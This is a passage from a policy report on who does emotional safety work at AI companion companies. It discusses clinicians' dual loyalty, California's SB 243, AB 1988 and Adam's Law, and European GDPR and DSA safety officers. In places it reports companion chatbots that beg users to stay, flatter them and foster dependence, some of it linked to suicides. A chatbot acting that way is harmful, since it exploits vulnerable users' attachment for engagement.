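A therapist at EVA AI would have the same power over the product as any other contractor, unless the company gave her more. No licensing board can order an app to stop sending late-night messages because a licensed therapist thinks it should.

A licence also doesn't show that the therapist understands language models. If a client tells her that his companion begs him to stay, she needs to know that this may result from training on what keeps people talking, and that engineers could change it. Otherwise she may treat it as a feature of the relationship, as she would if a human partner did the same. Bronstein thinks therapists need specific training to work with these clients, chiefly to avoid judging them. Brinsa worries that EVA AI would provide that training. He thinks the therapist also needs an independent account of how companion apps create attachment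 and make money from it.

The greatest difference is scale. Roughly 1.35 million people may show signs of suicidal planning in conversations with ChatGPT every week. Giving each of them one session would take 54,000 therapists, each holding 25 sessions a week. So most emotional safety work has to go into the model and the features around it. But the duties that come with a licence mostly apply to work with clients. If a psychologist writes a bad rule for a chatbot and a user is hurt, that user isn't her patient, has probably never heard of her, and is unlikely to complain to her licensing board.

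She still has obligations, because the APA's ethics code covers consulting and policy work as well as treatment. When an employer's demands conflict with the code, psychologists are supposed to point out the conflict, make their commitment to the code known and take reasonable steps to resolve the conflict. This gives a psychologist at an AI company a respectable reason to object, which an engineer may lack, but the company can still go ahead despite her objection.

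### Dual loyalty

Dual loyalty is the conflict between a clinician's duty to her patient and her duty to her employer. Company doctors have long faced it. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a doctor at the asbestos company Johns-Manville, reported on workers in Quebec whose X-rays showed asbestosis, a permanent scarring of the lungs. He advised against telling them while they could still work, so that they could live in peace and the company could benefit from their experience. Smith later became the company's medical director, and in the early 1950s he recommended warning labels on its asbestos products. Johns-Manville refused, and Smith testified years later that he had understood this as a business decision.

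Smith had a medical licence on both occasions. The first time, he seems to have adopted the company's interest as his own and described it as kindness to the men. The second time, he sided with the people at risk but could not make the company act. A therapist at a companion app could fail in either way, and the first would be harder to notice. Asbestosis shows up on an X-ray, but the therapist would have to judge for herself whether a client who talks to his companion for five hours a day is lonely and comforted or getting worse. If her income depends on the app, she might sincerely keep concluding that he is comforted.

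An independent therapist also has a conflict of interest, since she earns more if her client keeps coming. But her income doesn't depend on the app he may need to stop using. EVA AI could remove much of the conflict by paying into a fund that clients could spend on any licensed therapist, with no report back on whom they chose. It would lose the publicity of having its own therapist, so the offer would be good evidence that it cared more about the clients than about the publicity.

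### What Character.AI and Replika have disclosed

Larger companion companies have said little publicly about who does this work. Character.AI announced in October 2024 that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. Neither is a clinical job, and the company didn't say whether either person could hold back a release. Luka, which makes Replika, does not appear to have named a clinician with authority over how its companion answers distressed users.

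In its November 2025 advisory, the APA cited Character.AI and ChatGPT as examples of products with little or no evidence base, expert input or monitoring after release. The criticism about expert input was unfair to OpenAI, which had published its clinicians' study the month before. Character.AI has disclosed much less to answer the criticism.

Outsiders can learn a little more from the two companion companies' decisions than from their staff announcements. In February 2023 Replika abruptly stopped erotic role-play. Many users grieved as though they had lost a partner, and the company restored the feature for existing customers the next month. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to end open-ended chats for under-18s, it gave them about four weeks' notice and reduced their daily time in stages. This was closer to clinical practice, since therapists learn to end treatment gradually. But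 outsiders can't tell whether a clinician suggested it.

### Who could set a credential

No established body certifies people specifically for emotional safety work at AI companies. The APA is the obvious candidate, since it already has an ethics code, clinical standing and a detailed view of what companies should do. Its advisory recommends that psychologists take part "throughout the entire development process". It also recommends that developers add break reminders, limit a chatbot's memory to avoid creating the illusion of a continuous relationship, and make the chatbot seem less human. EVA AI sells memory and growing closeness, so a therapist there who followed the advisory would have to tell her employer to remove much of what its customers pay for.

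However, the advisory doesn't set an examination or criteria for choosing a company's psychologists. The APA's partnership with OpenAI, announced in August 2026, doesn't either. The partners plan guides for parents, and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance on AI and intervene. These resources could eventually become a syllabus for people who treat users, but not for those who design the product.

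OpenAI did not say in its announcement who pays for the work or whether the APA may publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. The APA's magazine still covered the harms the month after the announcement, in *Understanding “AI psychosis”* (2026), which describes psychologists' efforts to win safeguards for vulnerable users. But the APA has been too close to a powerful partner before. In 2015, an outside lawyer commissioned by the APA found that some of its officials had worked with the US Defense Department to keep the APA's rules loose for psychologists at military interrogations. Some of the people he criticised disputed his findings. After his report, the APA barred psychologists from national security interrogations. If the APA ever certifies people who work at OpenAI, it should first publish the terms of any payment.

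The AI Psychological Research Coalition is further from the companies. Fairplay (2026), a group that campaigns against marketing to children, announced the coalition's launch in February as the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition. Zak Stein, a psychologist, founded it with support from the University of North Carolina, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. Chatterjee (2026) reports in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* that the coalition's first conference, on 19 and 20 October, brought together psychologists, lawyers, parents and advocacy groups. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven urgent research areas, including acute crises, dependency and child development, and agreed to produce a literature review and keep it up to date.

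Policy and legal groups at the conference also committed to work with psychologists on frameworks for testing the safety of products, which may well be more useful than testing the people who make them. The coalition wants to help clinicians recognise and treat AI-related conditions, so it might one day train them. But the coalition's own literature review describes it as an effort to connect research and advocacy, and a company could object that its critics were examining its staff. A joint board with published funding might reduce both the coalition's distance from industry and the opposite problem, OpenAI's closeness to the APA.

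The closest available certificate is the AI governance credential from the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. It covers law, risk and oversight, but doesn't require any experience talking with suicidal people.

| | What a person must show | Who funds it | Whether anyone can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clinical licence | Education, supervised practice, examinations | Mainly fees from applicants and licence holders | Yes, the state board |
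| APA advisory | Nothing | The APA | No individual status to withdraw |
| APA partnership with OpenAI | Nothing | Not disclosed | No individual status to withdraw |
| AI Psychological Research Coalition | Nothing | University and non-profit backers; amounts not disclosed | No individual status to withdraw |
| IAPP AI governance certificate | A pass in an examination | Mainly fees from candidates and holders | Yes, the IAPP |

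### Whether companies should have to use clinicians

Clinicians have learned to disagree with people in pain without driving them away, which chatbots do badly. According to the APA's advisory, clinicians are trained both to support and to challenge patients. When a conversation ends with "you're the only one who gets me", a product manager may count a satisfied customer, while a clinician is more likely to ask who else the user has stopped talking to.

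Some evidence suggests that careful expert work on a product can help. A Dartmouth College team wrote conversations to illustrate evidence-based replies and trained a chatbot called Therabot on them. According to Fortune, people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders in a randomised trial had meaningfully reduced symptoms after using Therabot, and rated it about as highly as a therapist. However, Therabot was built for treatment, and the trial didn't compare licensed authors with unlicensed ones.

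However, a company could easily meet a legal requirement to employ a clinician with a token hire. It could give her 200 pages to sign and advertise her licence, much as Meta could point to its ethicist's approval of the chatbot rules. Her licence might even make things worse by reassuring users about a product she couldn't change.

Clinical training can also lead a therapist to look for a problem's cause in the user and overlook the app's part in it. About a third of the people in EVA AI's survey were jealous that their AI partner talked to others. A therapist may help a jealous man with his confidence, as Bronstein suggests. A designer might ask why the app presents a character as his devoted partner when thousands of others are dating her. Both can be right, but only changing the app would help the people who never book a session.

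People with lived experience of dependence or suicidal thoughts often notice such things. A woman who used a companion for a year may remember that she nearly quit twice and that a notification at 11 p.m. brought her back each time. A clinician might never think to ask about notifications. SmarterArticles reports that a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended that clinicians and people with lived experience, including young people, design mental health tools together. Youth leaders quoted in Stanford Medicine's *Spotlight on Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health and Wellbeing* asked technology companies to involve young people at every stage.

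One person's experience can mislead too. Someone who found a helpline message humiliating may want it removed, even though it would save somebody else. Former users also have no professional code to cite when a manager overrules them, and reading about other people's crises could bring back their own. A company that asks for their help should pay them and let them refuse to read a conversation. It should also include several former users, so that nobody has to speak for everyone who has been suicidal.

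The best case for a mandatory licence is therefore narrow. The law could require a licensed clinician to approve a companion's crisis protocol and leave companies free to hire former users, moderators and engineers for the other jobs. Clinicians have seen what happens when a frightened person receives a bad answer, and most would agree on which answers are worst. Deciding whether to send a notification at 11 p.m. takes less training, and the woman who went back twice may be a better judge of that than a clinician.

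## California's laws on crisis protocols, human review and audits

SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, requires companion chatbots in California to have a crisis protocol, but no clinician has to approve it. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which adds far more detailed protections for children. Between the two, the legislature considered AB 1988, which would have stopped some conversations until a person had read them. All three use the same definition of a companion chatbot and create emotional safety work, but they contain much less about who should do that work or what that person may change.

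### SB 243 and the published protocol

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content that involves suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details on its website. The enacted text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), doesn't require the company to name who wrote the protocol or who is responsible for it. A company could probably claim to have complied whether a psychologist spent three months on the protocol or a lawyer adapted a competitor's page in an afternoon.

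From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals the company's chatbots issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The office will post data from the reports online, but the referral counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two companion apps each have a million users, and one reports 5,000 referrals while the other reports 500. The second app's users may have fewer crises, or the app may be failing to refer nine in ten of the people it should. The law limits the report to the listed items, so companies can't include how many users they have or how many people called the helpline.

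One clause favours expertise by requiring companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. A researcher could cite it if her manager wanted to count only messages containing the word "suicide". But the law doesn't define "evidence-based methods" or appoint anyone to check them.

SB 243 relies on lawsuits for enforcement. Anyone injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees and a court order. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to listen to its safety staff, which may help those staff more than a better job title would. However, a lawsuit comes after the injury, and a company that followed a weak protocol may have a good defence.

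### The moderator in AB 1988

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced AB 1988 in February 2026, with Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services as its sponsor. In the original version, the chatbot would have responded to a crisis without anyone reading the conversation. If a user made a "credible crisis expression", the chatbot would have offered the number of the 988 crisis line. If the user then repeated or escalated the expression, the chatbot would have stopped replying for 20 minutes.

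In April, amendments replaced the timer with human review. The amended bill defined a credible crisis expression as a statement that reasonably indicates, in context, an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Companies could not rely on keywords alone to identify one. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to offer 988 and warn the user that another within 72 hours would pause the chat. If the user made another in that time, the chatbot would stop replying until a "human moderator" had reviewed the statements, chosen a course of action under the company's published policy and recorded the reasons for it. The moderator could restart the chat, suspend the account, or contact a relative or the police. *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the bill required a human "to take a hard look at the flagged conversation"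 but did not dictate the outcome.

The moderator would have had authority over individual conversations but not over the chatbot itself. Her written reasons could have protected her if someone later questioned a decision. If she noticed that one persona had talked with a dozen users about dying together, she could have handled each paused conversation, but the bill did not entitle her to have the persona changed or even to get an answer from its designers.

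Neither version of the bill required any training, qualifications or support for this moderator. She only had to be an employee or agent of the company, so an outsourcing firm could have supplied her. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended that the board, which licenses many of the state's therapists, support the bill, and raised no questions about who the moderators would be. Moderators arguably didn't need a licence, since the bill's findings describe most crisis line conversations as brief and nonclinical, but crisis lines do train the people who answer. The bill also barred companies from giving users any assessment of their risk during a pause, although the moderator would have had to make one privately to decide what to do.

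Utah has gone further in involving clinicians, though only for chatbots that offer mental health support. Its 2025 law gives a company a defence against certain legal claims if the company keeps a written policy that meets several conditions, including that licensed therapists help develop and review the chatbot. Companies don't have to meet these conditions, but those that don't can't use the defence.

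AB 1988 passed two Assembly committees, 14–0 and 16–0, and then the full Assembly. According to GovBuddy, a service that tracks legislation, Pellerin had three Senate committee hearings on the bill cancelled in June 2026, the last of which the Senate had listed as final. The bill therefore appears to have died in the Senate without a vote. The public record gives no reason for the cancellations.

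### How many moderators ChatGPT would have needed

The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988 (Pellerin)* (2026) considered what the bill would cost the state, including court time at about $1,000 an hour, but not how many moderators companies would have to employ. A rough estimate for ChatGPT needs six inputs. Two are OpenAI's: 900 million weekly users, 0.15% of whom show signs of suicidal planning or intent. The other four are assumptions:

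- 2% of users are in California. That makes 18 million people, a little under half of the state's population.
- Half of the Californians who show such signs do so again within 72 hours.
- A review takes ten minutes.
- A moderator spends 30 hours a week reviewing.

On these figures, 27,000 Californians would show such signs each week, and 13,500 of them would trigger a pause. Reviewing those pauses would take 2,250 hours, or the work of 75 moderators.

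The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Ten minutes may be too short to review a conversation that has run for months. The estimate also assumes that the detector never pauses anyone by mistake. If it wrongly paused 0.15% of Californian users each week, that would add 27,000 reviews, twice the number of real cases.

| What changes | Reviews a week | Moderators |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13,500 | 75 |
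| A review takes 20 minutes | 13,500 | 150 |
| The detector wrongly pauses 0.15% of users | 40,500 | 225 |
| Both | 40,500 | 450 |

OpenAI's 0.15% may also be too low for this purpose, because the bill covered threats to other people and a desire to harm oneself, which is broader than planning or intent.

Even 75 moderators would be too few, because the calculation leaves no spare time. An average of 80 pauses an hour would keep 13 or 14 moderators busy day and night. If more people are in crisis at two in the morning than at noon, a team of that size would leave many waiting. The amended bill set no deadline for a review, so a company could have saved money by employing fewer moderators and leaving users locked out for longer. Each moderator would also read 180 of these conversations a week, a heavy load given the harm similar work has done to content moderators.

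OpenAI could afford this. If we also assume that a moderator costs $80,000 a year, 75 would cost $6 million and 450 would cost $36 million. A small companion app would find it harder, because keeping one moderator on duty at all hours would take six people working 30 hours a week each, even if the app had only one pause a night.

### Objections to pausing the chat

A pause could hurt the person it is meant to help. Someone who has just told a chatbot that he wants to die may have nobody else to tell, and the chatbot would stop answering him. The moderator would read his words but wouldn't have to speak to him. The required warning that another such statement would end the conversation might also lead him to hide how he felt so that he could keep talking.

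The bill's supporters replied that suicidal moments often involve acute distress and narrowed thinking more than a fixed intention, and that interrupting them can reduce the urge to act. Didi Hirsch argued that timely human intervention can lower the risk within minutes. The research behind this argument concerns crisis counselling, in which a person talks to the caller, so it supports connecting the user to a counsellor much better than leaving him with a phone number and a chatbot that has stopped responding. Under the original 20-minute limit, he would at least have known when the chatbot would return. A better version might have kept the limit and required the company to offer a live conversation with a trained person during the pause.

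If the detector were poor, false alarms would annoy far more people than the bill helped. A novelist writing a suicide scene might trigger two warnings in an evening and lose access to her draft until a stranger had read it. The bill tried to prevent this by requiring attention to context. A human moderator could also quickly restore her access, but her case would still add to the queue ahead of someone in danger.

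Privacy is a related worry, because the bill would have required companies to scan every conversation for signs of crisis and let staff read some of the most intimate ones. The change would have been smaller at OpenAI, which already uses automated tools to monitor activity and lets staff review what the tools flag, according to a policy quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill would also have kept personal details out of the annual reports. It did not limit how long a company could keep the conversations or who besides the moderator could read them, though those limits would have been easy to add.

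Human review can also fail because the action that follows is too weak. The committee's analysis describes an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted the police. After the shooting, the company discovered that she had opened another account. AB 1988 would have required a published policy on notifying the authorities, but the company would still have written it.

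The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill because of its definition of a companion chatbot, which covers any system capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship. The association preferred New York's definition, which covers software that a company designs, markets or optimises to simulate such a relationship. The software must also remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. This definition would spare ordinary work tools from rules that make little sense for them, but it could also exclude an assistant that remembers a user's despair for months and discusses it nightly, as long as it never raises the subject first. Several of the deaths in the committee's analysis involved ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. The broader definition is better for a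 law about suicide, although it makes the staffing problem larger.

### What Adam's Law requires before release

Adam's Law keeps that definition. It is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. The law passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, and OpenAI supported it.

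A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide (Eichen and Leong, 2026), points out that most of the law doesn't apply to a company that keeps children out. The law would have done little for Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, unless OpenAI had chosen to treat all its users as children. SB 243's protocol still applies to adults.

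Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027. From then on, a company that allows children to use its chatbot must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed version, and must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds. The assessment must cover foreseeable physical harm and severe psychological harm "to a reasonable child". That phrase could cause problems, because a company might argue that a message that devastated a depressed child would not have seriously affected a reasonable one.

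The assessment must also describe any child safety expert the company consulted in developing new tests. Consultation is optional, but the requirement slightly encourages it because the auditor will be able to see if no expert is listed. A company that relied only on public benchmarks must explain why. A researcher seeking money for better tests can point out that this explanation will be awkward to write.

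The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, expressing romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often. By default, a child gets no push notifications and is limited to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

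These clauses could strengthen safety staff more than any new job title. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had to show that the harm he prevented outweighed the resulting loss of engagement. Under these clauses, a policy manager who objects to a flirtatious persona for 14-year-olds will only need to show that the law forbids it. She will still have to argue about what counts as "excessive" praise, but her clinical colleagues can help her with that.

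Families can sue over violations of the rules on crisis protocols, default settings and forbidden behaviour if a child suffers actual harm, which for emotional harm means serious distress. Only public prosecutors can sue over a missing risk assessment or audit. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If 2,000 children are affected, the maximum is $10 million for a negligent violation and $30 million for an intentional one, and the difference gives a company a good reason not to ignore a written warning from its own staff.

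Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in the rules for minors. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, it deletes those in SB 243, including the break reminder every three hours, but the replacements start six months later.

### When a company must tell a parent

Under the enacted text, a company that determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this doesn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child that it is doing so. Or it can give the child a quick, direct way to reach 988 or an equivalent helpline. A company could therefore comply by offering the helpline without ever alerting a parent. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, described the duty more simply,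 writing that if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator "will be required to alert parents".

The duty to notify parents is firmer after a child has been harmed than when a message might still help them prevent the harm. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent if practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

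There are good reasons for the choice. Some parents are a danger to their children, and a teenager who expects her parents to be alerted may stop confiding in anyone. A helpline can connect her with a trained person at once, while her mother might not see a notification until morning. But a child who has decided to die may not contact the helpline, and a parent in the next room would help many children more. The law could have required both a helpline referral and a parental alert whenever a linked account exists and the alert would be safe.

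Deciding whether an alert is safe is difficult. Suppose a 15-year-old writes that she has taken her father's sleeping pills to her room and that he will kill her if he finds out. What she says about her father may be a figure of speech or a reason not to call him. A social worker would want to know much more before deciding. Adam's Law doesn't require a social worker, or any human, to make this judgement, so a company could leave it to a classifier. AB 1988 proposed human review, but the law that passed doesn't require it.

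### Who audits, and what the auditor signs

Independent auditors will check whether companies comply. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, with another every two years. A company must also complete an audit before it releases a substantial change that its risk assessment shows to be riskier for children. This is close to launch-blocking authority, but the auditor does not have to approve the change, and the company's own assessment determines whether the rule applies. OpenAI's required tests before its April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy, and a risk assessment that also left it out would not have triggered an audit.

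Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps, whose income depends most directly on users' attachment.

Lead auditors will probably never have to certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the legislature's summary of the law includes that requirement. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains two versions of the audit section, and the one with the perjury clause takes effect only if a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, fails to become law in time. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September, the day before Newsom signed Adam's Law. New California laws normally take effect the following January, so the version without the perjury clause should apply.

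AB 1405 replaces the threat of prosecution with a registration requirement. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register with a state agency and sign and date a statement that the audit followed the rules. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration resembles a licence in that an auditor who loses it can no longer do the work. However, auditors don't have to pass an examination to register, and the state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

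The rules on independence are fairly strict. Auditors can't assess systems they helped to build, or assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months. The team must collectively have any specialised expertise the audit needs, which for a suicide protocol should mean someone with clinical knowledge. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final law bars this only during the audit, which gives auditors who hope to work for the company later a reason to be lenient.

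There may also be a gap in the rules for the first audits. AB 1405's rules bind registered auditors, but registration becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2029, the day the first audits are due. A company that completes its audit in 2028 could use an unregistered auditor, who would have to be an "independent third-party auditor" but would not be bound by the detailed rules on conflicts of interest.

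The audits are weaker than lawmakers once planned. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* describes an earlier draft that would have required companies to undergo an audit every year and send the full report to the Attorney General, who would also have written the rules on who could be an auditor. Child safety researchers could have seen the reports under confidentiality agreements. The final law still requires an independent audit, but only every two years. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause, and researchers get no access. The public will see a "high-level summary" on the company's website.

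Adam's Law requires a "responsible officer" of the company to attest that the summary sent to the Attorney General is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. It does not require any particular person inside the company to vouch for anything else, including the chatbot itself. By contrast, Europe's rules for the largest online platforms require a compliance officer.

Neither Adam's Law nor AB 1405 specifically protects a company's safety staff from retaliation, and AB 1405's whistleblower protections cover only people who work for the auditor. California's general whistleblower law may still help, because it covers employees who report suspected breaches of state law. Because of Adam's Law, from July 2027 those reports may include a tester's complaint that a chatbot flatters children too much, which would previously have been only a disagreement with her manager.

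The most promising clause for these staff appears in both versions of the audit section. It requires the auditor to assess the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for its child safety controls, and the summary for the Attorney General must cover the finding. The law does not define empowerment or set a minimum. Suppose an auditor in 2029 finds that a vice-president for child well-being sees each risk assessment two days before launch and has never delayed a launch. The auditor would have to address this in the report. The Attorney General probably couldn't order the company to give the vice-president more power on that ground alone, but would know to ask about the vice-president's role if a child were later hurt.

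## Safety roles that the law protects in other fields

Adam's Law requires auditors to assess whether a company has empowered its senior child safety staff, but it doesn't define empowerment. The rules for three European jobs are more specific. A data protection officer checks how an organisation uses people's personal information. Compliance officers at the largest online platforms check whether their employer manages the risks its service creates. In England, a clinical safety officer checks that health software is unlikely to harm patients. The organisation being checked appoints and pays all three.

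| | Data protection officer | Head of compliance at a very large platform | Clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required background | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice | Relevant qualifications, knowledge and experience | Current registration as a clinician, plus safety training |
| What she may see | Personal data and how the company uses it | Not listed, but she must have enough authority and resources to monitor compliance | The hazard log and other safety documents |
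| Power over a release | None | None | Can refuse to approve the safety case |
| If the company ignores her | A regulator can act if the company has broken the law | The European Commission can act if the company has broken the law | The product may not get NHS approval |

### A data protection officer who advises but doesn't decide

Articles 37 to 39 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, set out the position of data protection officer. Public bodies must appoint an officer, as must organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or using sensitive information, such as health data, on a large scale. A companion app that stores what thousands of users tell it about their depression would very probably need one. The officer can be an employee or an outside contractor.

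An organisation must involve its data protection officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, and give her the resources and access she needs. Nobody may instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them. She reports directly to the highest level of management.

The ban on instructions protects the data protection officer's opinion, but the company still makes the decision. If she concludes that a feature puts users at high risk, the head of product can't order her to write "low", but he can launch the feature anyway. She has no power to issue instructions, according to Thomas Helbing's *Data Protection Officer (Articles 37-39 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary. Articles 37-39 also don't require the company to answer her in writing.

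A data protection officer's link to the regulator may be worth more to her than the ban on her employer instructing her in that role. She is the regulator's contact point inside the company and may consult it, where appropriate, on any matter. She can therefore call the regulator about her employer's new product as part of her job, which in most other jobs would be whistleblowing.

### What European regulators found

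Twenty-five data protection authorities jointly examined in 2023 whether the data protection officer role worked, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they sit, published the results in *Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 of them from organisations. A company that ignores its officer is unlikely to tell a regulator, and the officers who replied for themselves were less positive than the organisations.

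| Average share of respondents who said that | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| the officer is always consulted on data protection issues | 28% | 21% |
| the officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| the organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |

Part of the gap may come from differences between countries, because most authorities questioned only one of the two groups. Even the organisations' own 28% is low, given that the law requires them to involve the officer in every such issue. But the questionnaire didn't define "issue", so some respondents may have counted trivial ones.

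The figures on advice are more encouraging. About 85% of the officers thought their organisation followed their opinions, counting those who answered "good" as well as "very well". That is impressive for advisers without a veto. But the question didn't separate advice to reword a privacy notice from advice to abandon a profitable product, so a company could easily follow all the advice about wording and still never abandon a product when advised to.

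Other answers suggest that many officers are less independent than the GDPR intends. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said the officer received instructions on how to do her tasks, which the law forbids. Only about a third always recorded their reasons when they rejected her advice. On average, 17% didn't expect her to report to top management at all, and the most common reporting frequency was once or twice a year. An officer who meets the directors once a year can do little about a feature that engineers build and release between meetings.

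Reports of dismissal or punishment were rare, ranging from 0% to 4.35% depending on the country. The ban on retaliation may be working, or few officers may object strongly enough to provoke retaliation. The figures may also be low because most of the replies came from employers, who would have been reporting their own conduct. One authority pointed to a less visible form of pressure: an officer may keep quiet for fear of losing a budget that the company controls. In the median country, more than half of the officers who had a budget didn't manage it themselves.

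A company that breaks the rules on the officer's position risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ten of the authorities had enforced these rules before the review. Poland's authority, for example, had fined an organisation that didn't involve its officer in its handling of data. In the Netherlands, the officer's position had been a factor in several fines, but mostly as an aggravating circumstance. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to consult the officer than to follow her recommendations.

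### Conflicts of interest and dismissals in court

The GDPR lets a data protection officer hold other jobs if they don't create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of an officer at a German company who also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The court held that a conflict may exist when an officer's other job involves deciding why and how the company uses personal data, because the officer would then be checking their own decisions. It left national courts to judge each case. Germany's Federal Labour Court later decided that the two jobs were incompatible and that the company could remove the works council chair as its data protection officer.

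This limit matters to anyone who wants to copy the role for emotional safety. A safety lead who decides what a companion may remember about its users is deciding how the company uses their data, so she probably couldn't also be the company's data protection officer and have that role's legal protection unless she gave up the decision. She might be able to veto other people's designs and still be independent, but that would be harder to argue if she regularly negotiated changes to the designs and then approved the result.

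The GDPR forbids a company to dismiss a data protection officer for doing her job, but not for other reasons, such as saving money. German law goes further and lets employers dismiss many officers only for a serious reason. In June 2022 the CJEU ruled on the case of an officer whom the company Leistritz had dismissed during a reorganisation. It accepted that a country may give officers this extra protection, as long as companies can still remove one who is unfit for the work. The German rule helps because an officer doesn't have to prove that her employer's stated reason is false. Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI illustrates how hard it is for outsiders to establish the real reason.

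Germany now plans to narrow this protection. de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a German privacy blog article, describes a draft law of 27 November 2026 that would limit the extra protection to data protection officers whose appointment EU law requires. The draft would also abolish Germany's own requirement to appoint an officer at any company where 20 people constantly work with automated data processing. An officer at a 30-person firm could lose both the legal requirement for her job and her special protection on 1 January 2028, because the draft has no transition period. If the firm kept her voluntarily, she would still have the basic GDPR protections.

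The changes under discussion at EU level are much smaller. One proposed amendment would have altered a company's duty to give the regulator its officer's contact details. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, dropped that amendment. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments settled their position in October and would next negotiate with the European Parliament.

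### Compliance officers at the largest platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, has rules for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) describes these as its most prominent rules. Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials the DSA* explains that the companies must assess the risks their services create for society, take measures against them and pay for independent audits. The risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being, so the DSA is closer to emotional safety than the GDPR, whose officers have to approach the subject through personal data.

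Article 41 requires each of these companies to have a compliance function with sufficient authority and resources. *DSA Recital 99*, part of the act's explanatory introduction, adds that the function should be independent of operations, so its officers shouldn't answer to the people who build and sell the product. The head of the function reports directly to the management body, usually the board, and may warn it about risks. The company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

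This protects her from a head of product who wants her removed after an argument, but not from the board. If she opposes a launch that the directors want, those same directors decide whether to approve her removal. A data protection officer can at least argue in court that her employer dismissed her for doing her job, whereas Article 41 only determines who must agree to the removal.

The DSA compliance function has a broader duty than the GDPR data protection officer. The data protection officer advises on risk assessments when the company asks, while DSA compliance officers must ensure that the company identifies its risks and takes reasonable measures against them. If nobody has assessed a new feature, the compliance officers can act without being asked.

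Independent auditors check every year whether platforms comply with the DSA, including Article 41, and platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. If the audit result isn't positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't, and it must later publish this reply. Few safety specialists have a right to such a reply when they raise a concern. A head of compliance whose concern the directors have ignored could take it to the auditor, who might include it in the recommendations.

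But the platform chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor can also confirm that a compliance function has staff, a budget and regular meetings with the board without learning whether the function has ever changed a product. A favourable finding on Article 41 is therefore better evidence that the function is well organised than that it influences the company's decisions.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, against X in December 2025, was about the site's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The decision didn't settle how much authority is "sufficient" for a compliance officer. Most companion apps are outside these rules. They have too few users, and a service is a platform under the DSA only if it spreads users' content to the public, which a private chat with a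 companion doesn't do.

### A clinician who signs the safety case

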